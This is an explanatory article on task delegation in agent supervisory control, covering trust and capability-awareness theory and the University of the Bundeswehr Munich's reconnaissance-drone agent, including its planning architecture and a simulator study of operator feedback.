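# Task delegation in agent supervisory control: how an agent can know what it can be trusted to do

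## Delegation, supervisory control and capability awareness

Task delegation in agent supervisory control means handing tasks to an artificial agent that runs other machinery. In ordinary supervisory control, a person sets a machine's tasks, monitors it and intervenes, while the machine closes the control loops by measuring the effects of its actions and correcting them. In agent supervisory control, a software agent takes tasks from the person and supervises the lower-level automation. The phrase comes from research at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich on unmanned aircraft that carry such an agent on board.

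A person who delegates tasks to an agent has to judge which ones it can carry out. This is easier if the agent has reliable knowledge of its own abilities, which researchers call capability awareness. Most of the ideas behind it come from the engineering psychology of the 1950s to the 1980s and from later work on trust between software agents.

### Supervisory control and its levels

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and applied psychologist at MIT, developed the concept of supervisory control from work on remote manipulators. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Sheridan (2020) compares the person's role to that of a boss with a human subordinate. The original problem was delay, because someone on Earth steering an arm in space sees every movement late and has to move, stop and wait before moving again. If the person sends a goal instead, a computer near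 the arm can reach it using its own sensors. In a review of research needs for space, Sheridan notes that supervisory control also helps when there is no delay, because an arm that is about to drop something must react faster than a distant operator can.

The supervisor has five functions: planning what to do, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring its execution, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. A manipulator system from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory in the late 1970s shows them on a small scale. An operator who wanted a mechanical arm to take nuts off bolts first worked out the sequence. To teach it, the operator placed the hand on a nut, pressed a button to record the position, and added a grasp and a half-turn. The program then had the arm pull on the nut and measure the force. High resistance meant that the nut was still on the bolt, so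 the arm went back for another turn. The operator watched and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. A sequence that worked went into a file called NUT-OFF for reuse.

The feedback a supervisor receives matters as much as the instructions the supervisor sends. Sheridan lists this feedback as accomplishments, difficulties, concerns and, on request, raw sensor data. A machine can report only the difficulties it can detect, and the program for the arm could detect only a nut that would not come off.

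*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a scale of ten levels of automation, based on how much the computer decides. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, while at level 6 it chooses an action and gives the person time to stop it. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere and doesn't respond, the computer does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

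A single number on the scale rarely describes a whole system. For example, a drone may hold its altitude without reporting it but need approval to change its route. The scale also describes only who makes a decision, not how well they make it.

### Why fixed lists failed

An obvious way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the two in eleven statements written for a study of air traffic control. He judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks and handling many operations at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011) observe in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers still cite the list after sixty years of criticism.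 They attribute its survival to its merits as a scientific theory, including its plausibility.

A list of what people and machines each do well can be plausible and still be a poor guide to delegating a particular task. Its entries go out of date as machines improve, most plainly the one on pattern recognition. It also compares people and machines in general, whereas a supervisor needs to know what a particular machine can do now, with the fuel and sensors it has left. By 1963, Jordan was arguing that the comparison itself was a mistake, because people and machines complement each other and have to share functions.

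The most lasting objection concerns how the division of labour affects the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and other process industries, starts from a designer who automates everything a machine can do. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and gets little support for doing them. The main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly under these conditions. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes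 early to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

Fitts's approach treats human ability as given, but the work it assigns erodes that ability. Bainbridge, following several engineers of the period, called the approach "no longer sufficient". Bainbridge's paper is based on earlier studies and experience in plants. It includes no experiment comparing divisions of labour, so it does not show how much automation is too much. It does establish that somebody has to check the assumption that "the person will take over".

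Bainbridge also advised against designing automatic systems to degrade gracefully, meaning that their performance worsens gradually instead of collapsing, although such lists include this as a human strength. A controller that compensates for a growing fault also hides it until nobody can control it. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An agent that reports what it can no longer do meets this requirement earlier than one that only fails visibly.

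If no fixed division of tasks works, the division can change while the system runs. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level of automation, for instance by taking over a task when it detects that the operator is overloaded. In adaptable automation, the operator makes the change. Some authors use "adaptive" for both. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, tried to define the terms more precisely and distinguished the authority to allocate tasks from the level of automation. Letting the system make the change spares a busy operator a decision, but the change can surprise them at a bad moment.

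### Delegation and the beliefs behind it

Delegation is a form of adaptable automation in which the person picks the task, decides how tightly to specify it, and keeps the right to take it back. For example, "Photograph the bridge before noon" lets a drone choose its route and altitude, while a list of waypoints leaves it almost no choice. Delegating also takes work, because someone has to decide what to hand over, give the instruction, and monitor the result. If this takes more effort than the task itself, the person may as well do the task.

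Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council, gave an early account of what a person must believe in order to delegate sensibly. Their *Principles of trust for MAS* (1998; MAS stands for multi-agent systems) describes trust as a bet. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) gives a fuller argument, treating trust as the mental counterpart of delegation. Two beliefs form the core of trust. The first is that the delegate can produce the result (competence). The second is that the delegate will in fact do so, because it has formed the intention and is steady enough to stick to it (willingness). For a machine, willingness means pursuing the task as the person meant it, without declining it or dropping it for a competing goal, and need not imply feelings or wishes.

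Castelfranchi and Falcone's list also says that the person should believe the delegate knows it can do the task. They call this self-confidence, and remark that it is hard to trust someone who lacks it. They do not ask how the delegate came by that knowledge or how accurate it is, which are engineering questions for an artificial agent.

They also give trust a number. The degree of trust is a product of how strongly the person holds three beliefs:

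degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity covers outside conditions such as weather, access and interference. The formula multiplies its terms, so trust falls quickly, and three beliefs held at 0.9 each give only about 0.73. It assumes that the three are independent, but Castelfranchi and Falcone write elsewhere in the same paper that an able delegate also notices outside problems and creates its own opportunities. The product is better used as a reminder of what can go wrong than as a way to calculate trust.

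Some economists would replace beliefs about a delegate with a single probability of success. Oliver Williamson argued that "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of a commercial decision once the probabilities and payoffs are known. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that two delegates with the same chance of success can call for different treatment. One may be excellent but face a nearly impossible task, while the other is unreliable but faces an easy one. Better conditions would help the first, and training or closer control would help the second. Their reply seems right about remedies but is less convincing about whether to delegate, which depends mostly on the overall chance of success. A drone that reports a 60 per cent chance of success gives its supervisor a reason to hesitate, and if it adds that the problem is fog over the target, the supervisor can also consider waiting an hour.

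### What an agent can do, may do and knows

Here, a capability is something an agent can do now. A useful description of a capability includes its preconditions, the resources it needs and its effect. For example, a drone with a working camera can photograph a bridge if it has enough fuel to get there and enough light when it arrives. The effect is an image on the operator's screen. If there isn't enough light, the drone temporarily lacks this capability, even though it still has a camera.

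Authority is a separate matter: it covers what the agent is permitted to do. A drone may be perfectly able to cross a border that its orders forbid it to cross, and it may have clearance to land on a runway that its damaged landing gear rules out. Confusing the two leads to the wrong repair. A supervisor can grant a missing permission in a second, and no permission will mend the landing gear. When an agent turns down a task, the person therefore needs to know which of the two was missing. (Robots that decline instructions have other grounds as well.)

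Capability awareness is the agent's knowledge of which capabilities it has and which are available at the moment. The supervisor also has a mental model of what the agent can and will do, and the two can come to differ without anyone noticing. If the agent's camera fails in flight, the agent may detect the fault at once while the supervisor goes on planning photographs. The agent can also be wrong, as when an experienced supervisor knows that a sensor is unreliable in rain but the agent's software doesn't account for rain. Good reporting by the agent brings the supervisor's mental model closer to the agent's view of its capabilities, which is an improvement only where the agent's view is more accurate.

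### When to delegate: an illustration

A simple rule shows what accurate self-knowledge is worth. The rule and its numbers are an illustration and describe no actual system. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure, and H the value the person gets by doing the task personally. Delegating has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. It beats H when

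p > (H + L) / (G + L)

If G = 10, L = 40 and H = 2, the threshold is 42/50, or 0.84. An agent that reports a success probability of 0.9 gets the task, since the expected value of delegating is 9 − 4 = 5, against 2 for keeping it. But if the agent's true success rate on such tasks is 0.7, the expected value is 7 − 12 = −5. The agent's overestimate then leaves a supervisor who applied the rule correctly 7 worse off, in expectation, than if it had kept the task.

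Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rates. A calibrated agent succeeds at about nine in ten of the tasks for which it reports a confidence of 0.9. Likewise, a supervisor's trust is calibrated when it matches how often the agent succeeds. Understating confidence also reduces the supervisor's payoff. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but reports 0.7 does not get the task, and the supervisor receives 2 instead of 5. In this example, overstatement reduces the payoff by 7 and understatement by 3, so a designer who cannot eliminate the error has some reason to prefer an agent that understates its confidence.

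That verdict changes if the supervisor can catch a failing task early enough to limit the loss to 10, because the threshold then drops to 0.6. The agent with a true rate of 0.7 is now worth using, with an expected value of 4, and its inflated report does no harm. Supervision can thus make up for some poor calibration, provided that the person is able to step in. Bainbridge's operator often could not step in effectively, for lack of practice and up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state.

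Calibration is also not enough by itself. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 per cent of its easy tasks and 50 per cent of its hard ones, and meets equal numbers of each. If it reports 0.7 every time, its reports match its overall success rate but don't help the supervisor choose which tasks to delegate. Under the original stakes, the supervisor keeps every task and gets a payoff of 2 each time. If the agent instead reports 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.5 for hard ones, the supervisor delegates only the easy ones, and the average payoff rises to 3.5. In research on trust in automation, "resolution" refers to a supervisor's ability to distinguish between more and less trustworthy performance, and an agent's reports about itself need the same quality.

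Castelfranchi and Falcone's model includes a limit on acceptable damage, which expected value leaves out. Some failures would be so damaging that a person will refuse to delegate, however unlikely the failure and however large the gain. A more accurate estimate of p does not change that decision, so the person keeps the task or finds a way to make failure less damaging.

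## The Munich drone agent: how it represents what it can do

Flying a military drone has usually taken several people at once, each with a fixed role. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich wanted a single operator to run a whole mission, so they put a cognitive agent on board to take over part of the work. *Implications for operator interactions in an agent supervisory control relationship* (Clauss and Schulte, 2014) describes how the agent stands between the operator and the aircraft. Clauss and Schulte's second paper of that year, *Task delegation in an agent supervisory control relationship*, covers the agent's capability awareness. The fullest account is Clauss's German dissertation, *Agent Supervisory Control als Ansatz zur auftragsbasierten Delegation eines kognitiven Agenten* (Clauß, 2016).

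### Subordinate and supervisor

The agent works under the operator and supervises the aircraft's conventional automation: the route planner, the flight management system, the camera with its image processing, and the data link to the ground station. The operator decides which buildings to look at and in what order, while the agent configures the automation, issues commands and checks the results. Planning shrinks more than any of Sheridan's other supervisory functions when an agent performs it. Clauß gives the agent neither the ability nor the authority to set its own goals, so it plans only how to carry out the operator's list.

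Clauß chose a subordinate agent, which works under the operator. In a 2010 framework, Onken and Schulte distinguish this kind of agent from an assistant, which works beside the operator towards the same goals. They rate the assistant more highly, but it is much harder to build because it has to observe the operator's state and interpret the operator's behaviour.

The immediate forerunner, from the same institute, was Uhrmann's *Auftragsbasierte multi-UAV-Führung aus dem Helikoptercockpit durch kognitive Automation* (2013). In it, a helicopter commander guided drones by giving abstract tasks to their onboard agents, much as an officer leads people in a hierarchy. The commander could state a task loosely or specify it with intermediate tasks, and Uhrmann called the degree of detail "stringency". In a complex military scenario, commanders used three drones sensibly alongside their cockpit duties.

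Clauß criticized this scheme for treating the agent almost entirely as a recipient of orders. Stringency was partly meant to express the commander's trust, but the scheme largely neglected the information the commander would need from the agent to adjust that trust during a mission. The extra layer of software makes the problem worse, because the more the agent decides, the harder it is for the operator to see why the aircraft does what it does. Clauß therefore asked what feedback would help a person supervise such an agent, and what the agent would have to know about its own automation to provide it.

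### Capabilities as symbols

The agent translates each automation function into a capability, a symbolic entry that lists the task and its preconditions, resources and effect. Symbolic here means a statement such as "vehicle detection is available" rather than a value such as a camera angle in degrees. The entries share a common form, so the agent can chain them. If reconnaissance requires the drone to be at the target, and flying there has that effect, the agent schedules the flight first.

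The agent's planner does not depend on how a function works internally. Changing the autopilot or camera changes the available capabilities but not the planning method, which later allowed Clauß to fly the same agent on two different aircraft. The designer decides how detailed the capability entries are. More detailed entries let the agent plan more flexibly, but they take more work to write and give the planner more to search through.

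The availability of a capability changes with the state of the aircraft and its surroundings. While planning, the agent compares each capability's preconditions with the state it predicts for that point in the plan, so a capability that is unavailable now may be available three steps later. During the flight, the agent uses live feedback from the automation instead of the prediction. It can also plan to regain a capability. For example, if it cannot transmit data from its current position, it can use stored knowledge of the data link's radiation pattern to work out where the aircraft would have to fly to transmit.

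The operator sees a coarser version, in which a component called ReX (short for "reactive extension") combines the status of individual functions into capabilities of the aircraft as a whole. The entry for recording, for instance, covers both the sensor and the storage of its data. The implementation has seven such entries, all yes or no: automatic take-off and landing, route planning, waypoint following, recording, vehicle detection, person detection and data transmission. Clauß deliberately withholds the layers beneath them because full transparency would give the operator one more layer to monitor, and the agent was meant to reduce monitoring.

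These entries also limit the orders the operator can give. When the operator clicks on a building or road on the map, the menu offers only tasks that suit that object and the drone's available capabilities. Clauss and Schulte write that the agent uses its capability awareness to correct mismatches in the human's mental model. The menu can do this before the operator gives an impossible order.

Eight actions build on the seven capabilities. The table shows six of these actions as Clauß modelled them, leaving out take-off and the search for people.

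| Action | Capability required | Other main preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create flight plan | Route planning | None of the usual threat checks | A valid route that avoids known threats |
| Fly to a place | Waypoint following | Valid flight plan; a permitted corridor for crossing the front line | Drone is at the place |
| Reconnoitre | Recording or data transmission | Drone is at the target | Target counts as reconnoitred |
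| Scan for vehicles | Vehicle detection | Drone is at the place | Place counts as scanned |
| Transmit data | Data transmission | Recordings on board; a link at the chosen place | Recordings reach the ground station |
| Land | Automatic take-off and landing | Drone is at a permitted airfield that is not hostile | Drone is on the ground |

Every action except creating a flight plan also requires that neither the drone nor its route be under threat. Some of these preconditions concern ability, such as having an automatic landing system, and others concern authority, such as the ban on hostile airfields. The planner treats both as conditions that are either met or unmet. This is convenient for planning, but when a plan fails, the operator cannot tell from the failure alone whether to look for a fault or relax a rule.

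### From a task list to commands

An order pairs an action with an object on the map, such as "reconnoitre" with a particular building. The operator sends the orders as a list, and the agent must keep to their sequence. The operator can add constraints of three kinds:

- Required behaviour takes the form of extra tasks that the agent must include as intermediate steps, such as using a particular runway. This is how Clauß reproduces Uhrmann's stringency.
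- Forbidden behaviour removes an option for a particular object, for example by ruling that runway out.
- Manual control reserves a function, such as steering the camera, for the operator during a given task.

An operator who trusts the agent can send it a bare list of tasks, while a warier one can spell them out in more detail, which takes more work.

The agent processes the list in three steps. Clauß split the process because the search for a plan grows very quickly with the number of objects and possible paths, and an aircraft has limited computing power. Solving the problem level by level is faster, but the combined result may not be the best overall plan.

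In **Evaluate**, the agent checks whether it needs a new plan by comparing the incoming task list with the goal it is already pursuing. If the current goal and its constraints are unchanged, it carries on and updates only the later tasks, so the operator can revise those without interrupting the current one. If they differ, the agent drops its plan and keeps the drone in a holding pattern while it makes another. It also gathers the goals, constraints, map state and available capabilities that the planner needs. In the earlier account by Clauss and Schulte, the agent reviews the tasks after supplementing them. Reviewing them first avoids a search when nothing important has changed.

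**Supplement** fills in what the operator left out. People rarely mention that a drone has to take off before it can photograph something, or that it needs a corridor to cross the front line. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions from the present state to the goal, favouring sequences that leave the most fuel. The agent sends the completed sequence to the operator's screen, where colours mark the steps as pending, active or finished. The operator can compare the agent's plan with what they intended before much of it has been carried out. If no sequence satisfies the constraints, the agent sends an error message stating the cause.

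**Decompose** turns each action into commands for the automation. For every action, the designers stored one or more procedures, which are fixed series of smaller operations. The agent discards any procedure that requires an unavailable capability and picks the highest of the rest in a preset ranking. It then fills in numbers such as coordinates and sensor angles, and these details stay on board.

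In Supplement, a cognitive architecture called COSA² does the planning, and a second program, ReX, handles most of the rest, including all contact with the operator. ReX monitors the automation five times a second, whereas COSA² takes in new data once every two seconds. Clauß added reflexes to ReX that move the aircraft away from imminent danger without waiting for a plan. COSA² then detects the changed situation and plans from there.

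### Conflicts the agent may not resolve

Plans also fail in flight, and the agent's response depends on how much of the plan it can save. If an obstacle blocks the route, the agent may only need to calculate a new route within the same sequence of actions. If the operator closes the corridor that the plan relies on, the sequence is no longer valid, and the agent has to find one that uses a different corridor. The agent makes both repairs itself. If there is no other corridor, no plan can satisfy the operator's instructions, so the agent reports the conflict and its cause and leaves the decision to the operator.

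Myers and Morley described in 2001 how an agent could rank its instructions and override the less important ones when they clash. Clauß considered giving the agent this independence but rejected the idea because the drone might then do something that the operator neither wanted nor expected. A clash therefore interrupts the operator, possibly at a busy moment, but the operator learns which instruction caused the trouble and can change it.

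When COSA² finds no plan, it stops working and gives no reason, so ReX has to diagnose the failure. ReX restarts COSA², restores its representation of the situation without the impossible goal, and uses a subset of the planner's rules to try to trace the failure to an object on the map or to the state of the drone. For example, if the operator has prescribed a corridor within range of enemy missiles, ReX can identify the threat to that corridor as the contradiction. Because ReX has only some of the planner's rules, it may find no cause for some failures. Adding a rule to the planner without a counterpart in ReX would create another failure that ReX can't explain.

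The agent repairs the problems it can and reports only the rest, which follows research on alarms. Frequent messages about problems the agent can handle tire operators and slow their response to important ones. Clauss and Schulte describe this as a balance between the operator's need for information and the risk of overload. But silent repairs can also hide a growing fault, as Bainbridge warned about automation. An agent that keeps finding new ways round new threats may not send an error message until it has no alternatives left. The displays of capabilities and of the current plan reduce this problem if the operator looks at them, but neither shows how many alternatives remain.

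### When the operator takes over a function

An operator who delegates tasks to the agent can still use the automation directly, for example to steer the camera along a road and dwell on whatever looks important. Without coordination, the camera would unexpectedly stop responding to the agent's commands. Clauß solves this by adding human abilities to the agent's list as "virtual" capabilities of the aircraft, which are inactive at first. When the operator reserves a function for a task, the corresponding entry becomes active with high priority, and the planner has to use it.

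Clauß calls it capability substitution when a person does something that the drone could do itself, such as detecting vehicles in the video, and capability addition when the person contributes something that the drone lacks. In both cases the plan shows when the manual part begins. At that point the agent informs the operator and hands over control, and it resumes control when the work is finished. The agent can tell from the aircraft's state that a manual landing is over, but it cannot tell when a person has finished studying a video, so the operator has to confirm that.

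The agent can also ask for help. If a task requires a landing and the drone has no automatic landing system, the agent can ask a safety pilot on the ground to land it. If the operator rejects the request, the agent stops processing and reports that it cannot carry out the task list. The agent also asks permission before a specified action, and if the operator says no, it looks for a plan without that action.

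Human capabilities also have preconditions, above all a continuous data link, because an operator cannot steer a camera without seeing its picture. If the link drops during manual control, the agent tries to restore it. The scheme has no comparable condition for the quality of the person's contribution, so a tired operator and a fresh one activate the same entry. Rudnick (2024), in *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung*, later addressed the wider question of how an operator can vary the degree of automation.

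### A reconnaissance task beyond the data link

An invented case shows how these rules work together. A drone is circling on the enemy side of the front line. Its camera, recorder and transmitter work, but it is too far from the ground station to send video. A separate low-bandwidth radio still carries orders, as on one of the aircraft Clauß flew. The operator tells the drone to reconnoitre a building, which is also out of video range, and then to transmit all its data.

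In Evaluate, the agent finds that the list differs from its current goal. It drops the old plan, holds the drone in place and sets up the first goal, which is for the building to count as reconnoitred. It also has a prediction for each object on the map of whether the data link works there. According to these predictions, the link works at a marked point on the friendly side but not at the building.

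In Supplement, the planner looks for a way to reach the goal. Reconnaissance requires the drone to be at the building and to have either a live link or a recorder. The drone has a recorder, so the missing link does not block the task. The plan is to create a route, fly to the building and reconnoitre it, and this sequence appears on the operator's screen.

In Decompose, ReX chooses how to reconnoitre. A procedure that streams live video fails the capability check, so the remaining option is one that stores the video on board. ReX fills in the camera direction and a pattern of waypoints over the building, and the automation carries out the commands. When the recording is complete, the agent marks the building as reconnoitred, although nobody on the ground has seen the video yet.

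The second task matters because, if the operator had ordered only the reconnaissance, the agent would have finished with the video still on board. Its goal is now to transmit the data, which it cannot do from the building. The planner adds steps that the operator never mentioned: a new route, a flight to a permitted corridor, and a flight on to the point where the link should work. If several points would do, it favours the one that leaves the most fuel.

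The prediction may be wrong. If the drone reaches the point and has no connection, live feedback shows that transmission is unavailable, and the agent has to look for another point. If there is none, it reports the conflict.

Suppose the operator had also reserved the camera for manual control. The recorder no longer helps, because manual control requires a live link at the building and no detour can provide one there. The planner therefore finds no plan. A message that reported only the failure would leave the operator guessing whether the camera was broken, the route threatened or the corridor closed. If ReX traces the failure to the missing link, the operator can see that giving the camera back to the agent and accepting a recording would solve the problem.

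### Where the self-knowledge ends

Clauß, following Onken and Schulte, expects an agent with explicit goals and knowledge to be less brittle than conventional automation, because it can handle situations nobody scripted. The example partly supports this, since no designer had to foresee that combination of building, corridor and dead spot. But the agent was recombining parts its designers had already described, and it cannot discover a precondition they left out.

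The search for vehicles shows that the agent represents which functions are ready for use, but not how well they will work. It checks that the detection function is available and that the drone is in the right place. A scan counts as complete however many vehicles the software finds, and the agent leaves the images for people to evaluate. In thick fog it could therefore fly the whole pattern, detect nothing and mark the road as scanned, just as it would on a clear day with an empty road. A designer could add visibility as a precondition, but other missing preconditions could cause the same problem.

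Simplifications in the model can also mislead the agent. It checks the data link for a road or an area at the geometric centre. A long road with good reception in the middle therefore counts as connected along its whole length, and an operator who has reserved the camera may lose the picture towards the end of the road. Clauß treated threats more cautiously, and the entry for threats covers the whole road.

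Yes-or-no availability also loses information. The bandwidth of the data link varies over a mission, but the planner uses only whether transmission is possible. A designer has to decide how poor a connection can be and still count as available, and that decision fixes a level of risk for every later mission, whatever is at stake. The supervisor in the previous section weighed a probability of success against gains and losses, but this agent would not provide that probability. It also would not show how small risks build up over a plan. If five independent steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, all five succeed only about 77 per cent of the time, yet the agent would list each one as available.

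Yes-or-no conditions have practical advantages over probabilities. A planner can search through them quickly on a small computer, and an error message can name the condition that failed. An operator who reads "No data link at the target" knows what to change, which would not be clear from a 62 per cent chance of success. An agent could in principle use both, and some later robots do estimate their chances of success.

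The agent also cannot plan a sequence of tasks in advance. COSA² can pursue only one goal or several simultaneous ones, so ReX passes it the operator's task list one piece at a time. The agent may start the first task without having checked whether it can carry out the third, and the most efficient way of doing the first may leave the drone badly placed for the next. The operator's screen likewise shows the agent's detailed plan only for the current task. Someone deciding whether to delegate a whole mission can therefore learn from the agent only whether it has a plan for the first part.

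The agent's inability to set goals is different, because Clauß intended it. It leaves the choice of goals to the operator and makes the aircraft's behaviour easier to predict. The designers built in one standing aim, avoiding threats, and wrote it into the preconditions of the actions, so it cannot be weighed against other goals. An operator who considers a building worth a brief risk cannot get the planner to accept the flight by giving an ordinary task. The agent also does not act on opportunities unprompted. If a scan of the coast road detects a convoy, the agent adds the vehicles to the map and continues with its list. It follows them only if the operator gives a new order, which is possible only after the detections have reached the ground.

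## The Munich drone agent in tests with operators and in flight

An agent's knowledge of its own capabilities can be coarse and still help its operator. Clauß tested this in a simulator experiment with two versions of the agent, which planned in the same way and differed only in what they reported to the operator. *Experimental Evaluation of Varying Feedback of a Cognitive Agent System* (Denk, Clauss and colleagues, 2015) gives a short account of the experiment, and Clauß's dissertation gives the full results. The agent also flew on two real aircraft in 2014.

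### Two versions of one agent

Version A showed the drone's position and flight plan on a map. If it found no way to carry out an order, it reported the failure without giving the cause. Version B also showed the agent's plan and its progress, the available capabilities, and the cause of each planning failure. Clauß made version A by withholding this information from the operator's screen, so the agent was equally capable in both versions.

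The operators were fourteen master's students of aerospace engineering, aged 21 to 27. Thirteen were officers in the German armed forces and one was an exchange student from the United States. None had trained to operate drones or was familiar with the agent. Each flew two similar missions, always in the same order. Seven used version A for the first and B for the second, and the other seven did the reverse. This balances out most of the effect of practice, although Clauß concedes that learning may still have affected the second mission.

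The training may have favoured version B, because everyone practised on it. During practice the experimenter closed a flight corridor that the operator had prescribed, and the agent responded with the message "Corridor-B is unreachable". Operators who then flew with version A had just learned to use information that version A did not provide. Some of the difference between the versions could therefore come from losing a familiar aid, and a group trained only on version A might have coped better with it.

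### What went wrong in the missions

The drone started from a small friendly island and had to inspect targets on a larger hostile one. It could cross the front line only through designated corridors and had to stay out of range of missile sites. It had fuel for 10,000 metres of flight. Operators also had to watch the camera picture for suspicious vehicles. Clauß included this task only to keep them busy and did not score it.

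In the first mission, the operator had to search a bay and a coast road for vehicles, then scout a suspected ammunition depot and a suspected headquarters. As the drone approached the road, the experimenter switched off its vehicle detection and placed a missile site within range of the depot. The operator then had to skip the road and the depot and send the drone straight to the headquarters. On the way home, the experimenter closed the corridor ahead. The agent found another corridor without help if the operator had left the choice to it, but operators who had prescribed the corridor had to change their orders.

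The second mission covered the bay, the road and the depot. A missile site appeared on the route early on, and the agent flew around it without help. Near the depot the drone lost sensor guidance, the ability to point its camera, and could no longer carry out the reconnaissance. The operator had to give up the depot and order the drone home. (The dissertation's timetable lists the lost function as vehicle detection and adds that a corridor closed at the same moment.)

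### The nine hypotheses

Clauß predicted that version B would do better on nine measures. The table gives the average for each version. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the version had no effect, and Clauß treated values below 0.05 as significant. Some comparisons leave out one or two operators because of logging faults.

| Prediction for version B | Measure | A | B | p |
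|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lower workload | Questionnaire (0–100), initial planning | 17.6 | 20.5 | 0.414 |
| | Same, automatic replanning | 29.7 | 31.3 | 0.599 |
| | Same, operator's intervention | 38.8 | 37.9 | 0.946 |
| 2. Better situation awareness | Test score (0–18), automatic replanning | 13.5 | 12.6 | 0.194 |
| | Same, operator's intervention | 11.1 | 12.5 | 0.122 |
| 3. Higher trust | Rating (1–7) | 4.44 | 5.06 | 0.008 |
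| 4. Higher acceptance | Rating (1–7), interaction | 5.16 | 5.45 | 0.142 |
| | Same, behaviour when the situation changes | 3.95 | 4.70 | 0.011 |
| | Same, information provided | 4.32 | 4.50 | 0.283 |
| | Same, system as a whole | 4.63 | 5.42 | 0.005 |
| 5. More attention to the agent's information | Share of mission time | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.635 |
| 6. Fewer steps | Clicks, initial planning | 28.9 | 37.6 | 0.554 |
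| | Clicks, operator's intervention | 68.5 | 23.0 | <0.001 |
| 7. Less time | Seconds, initial planning | 33.8 | 38.9 | 0.588 |
| | Seconds, operator's intervention | 112.6 | 50.0 | 0.012 |
| 8. Fewer errors | Unworkable task lists sent during intervention | 2.15 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| 9. More missions completed within the fuel limit | Operators who managed it | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.219 |

The results confirmed the predictions about trust and errors. They confirmed the predictions about steps and time only for the operator's intervention in flight, and the prediction about acceptance on only two of its four scales. They did not confirm the predictions about workload, situation awareness, attention and mission success.

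With seventeen comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result if the versions were equivalent, so the findings from such a small group call for some caution. A strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.003. Only the results for clicks and errors during intervention remain significant. The correction is harsh because many of the measures overlap, but it suggests which findings are more reliable.

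### Repairing a failed plan

With version A, every operator sent at least one task list that the agent could not carry out before finding one that worked. With version B, eight of thirteen sent a workable list the first time. Very high click counts also became rarer. Operators needed 12 to 185 clicks with version A, while all but one needed 4 to 27 with version B. The exception needed 85.

This is easy to explain for the first mission. The map showed the missile sites in both versions, but version A did not show that vehicle detection was no longer available, so an operator who guessed wrong had to guess again. Clauss and Schulte wanted capability awareness to close that gap in the operator's mental model.

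Version B saved neither clicks nor time before take-off, and Denk and colleagues also report no significant effect in that phase. Every function worked at that point, so an operator who assumed that everything worked was right. The extra feedback became useful once the drone had lost a capability.

Which part of the feedback helped is less clear. Version B differed from version A in at least three ways, and Clauß acknowledges that the results apply only to the differences combined. The order menu may have been a fourth difference. It normally hides tasks that the drone cannot perform, but version A's interface did not receive the capability data, so its menu presumably still offered them. The messages about causes are the most likely source of the gain, because they appeared just when operators had to repair a plan. If so, a version that reported only causes, which Clauß did not test, would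 do nearly as well, and the permanent display of capabilities would add little.

Eye tracking might have helped to separate these effects, since it recorded the share of time operators spent looking at the agent's plan and messages. This share was below 5 per cent in both versions and, contrary to the prediction, slightly lower in version B. But the tracker reached the required accuracy for only half of the operators and discarded 20 to 25 per cent of its measurements. The operators may have paid little attention to the display, or the equipment may have measured their attention wrongly.

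The workload result is more puzzling, because version B roughly halved repair time but operators did not rate the work as any easier. The questionnaire could detect differences in workload, since the average rating across both versions doubled from 19 per cent during initial planning to 38 per cent during intervention. But individual ratings varied widely, from 2 to 52 per cent for initial planning with version B, and fourteen people are too few to reveal a modest effect amid that much variation. The situation-awareness test, in which operators answered questions about the mission while their screens were blanked, had a similar problem, so neither result shows that feedback makes no difference to workload or awareness.

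More operators completed the mission successfully with version B than with version A, but this is weak evidence that version B is better. Five operators stayed within the fuel limit only with version B and one only with version A, while the other seven had the same outcome with both. The statistical test depends only on the six whose outcomes differed, and even if all six had succeeded only with version B, the p-value would have been 0.031. Saving a minute on a repair could plausibly keep a mission within a tight fuel limit, because the drone keeps flying while the operator corrects the orders.

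The experiment also tested capability awareness in its easiest case. The experimenter switched functions off in software, so the agent always learned of the loss at once and reported it correctly. Clauß simulated no random faults, and no function was only partly degraded, a change that the agent's yes-or-no entries could have missed. The results therefore support passing accurate self-knowledge on to the operator, but they do not show how often the agent's self-knowledge would be accurate.

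It is also unclear how far the results extend to trained operators. Someone with years of experience might work out what had failed from the map and the aircraft's behaviour, and so gain less from being told. But they might also be running several drones, with less time to investigate each failure.

### More trust or better trust?

Clauß wanted the feedback to produce calibrated trust, but the hypothesis predicted only that trust would be higher. We can't tell whether a trust rating of 5.06 is better calibrated than one of 4.44 without knowing what the rating should have been.

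The trust score was the average of ten questionnaire items. One covered whether the system always carried out orders correctly, which is close to the ordinary meaning of trust. Others covered whether its behaviour was informative and understandable, and whether the operator felt well informed. Version B supplied more information, so it would tend to score higher on these items even if operators relied on the agent no more than before. The acceptance scores used the same items, so the rises in trust and acceptance are not independent findings.

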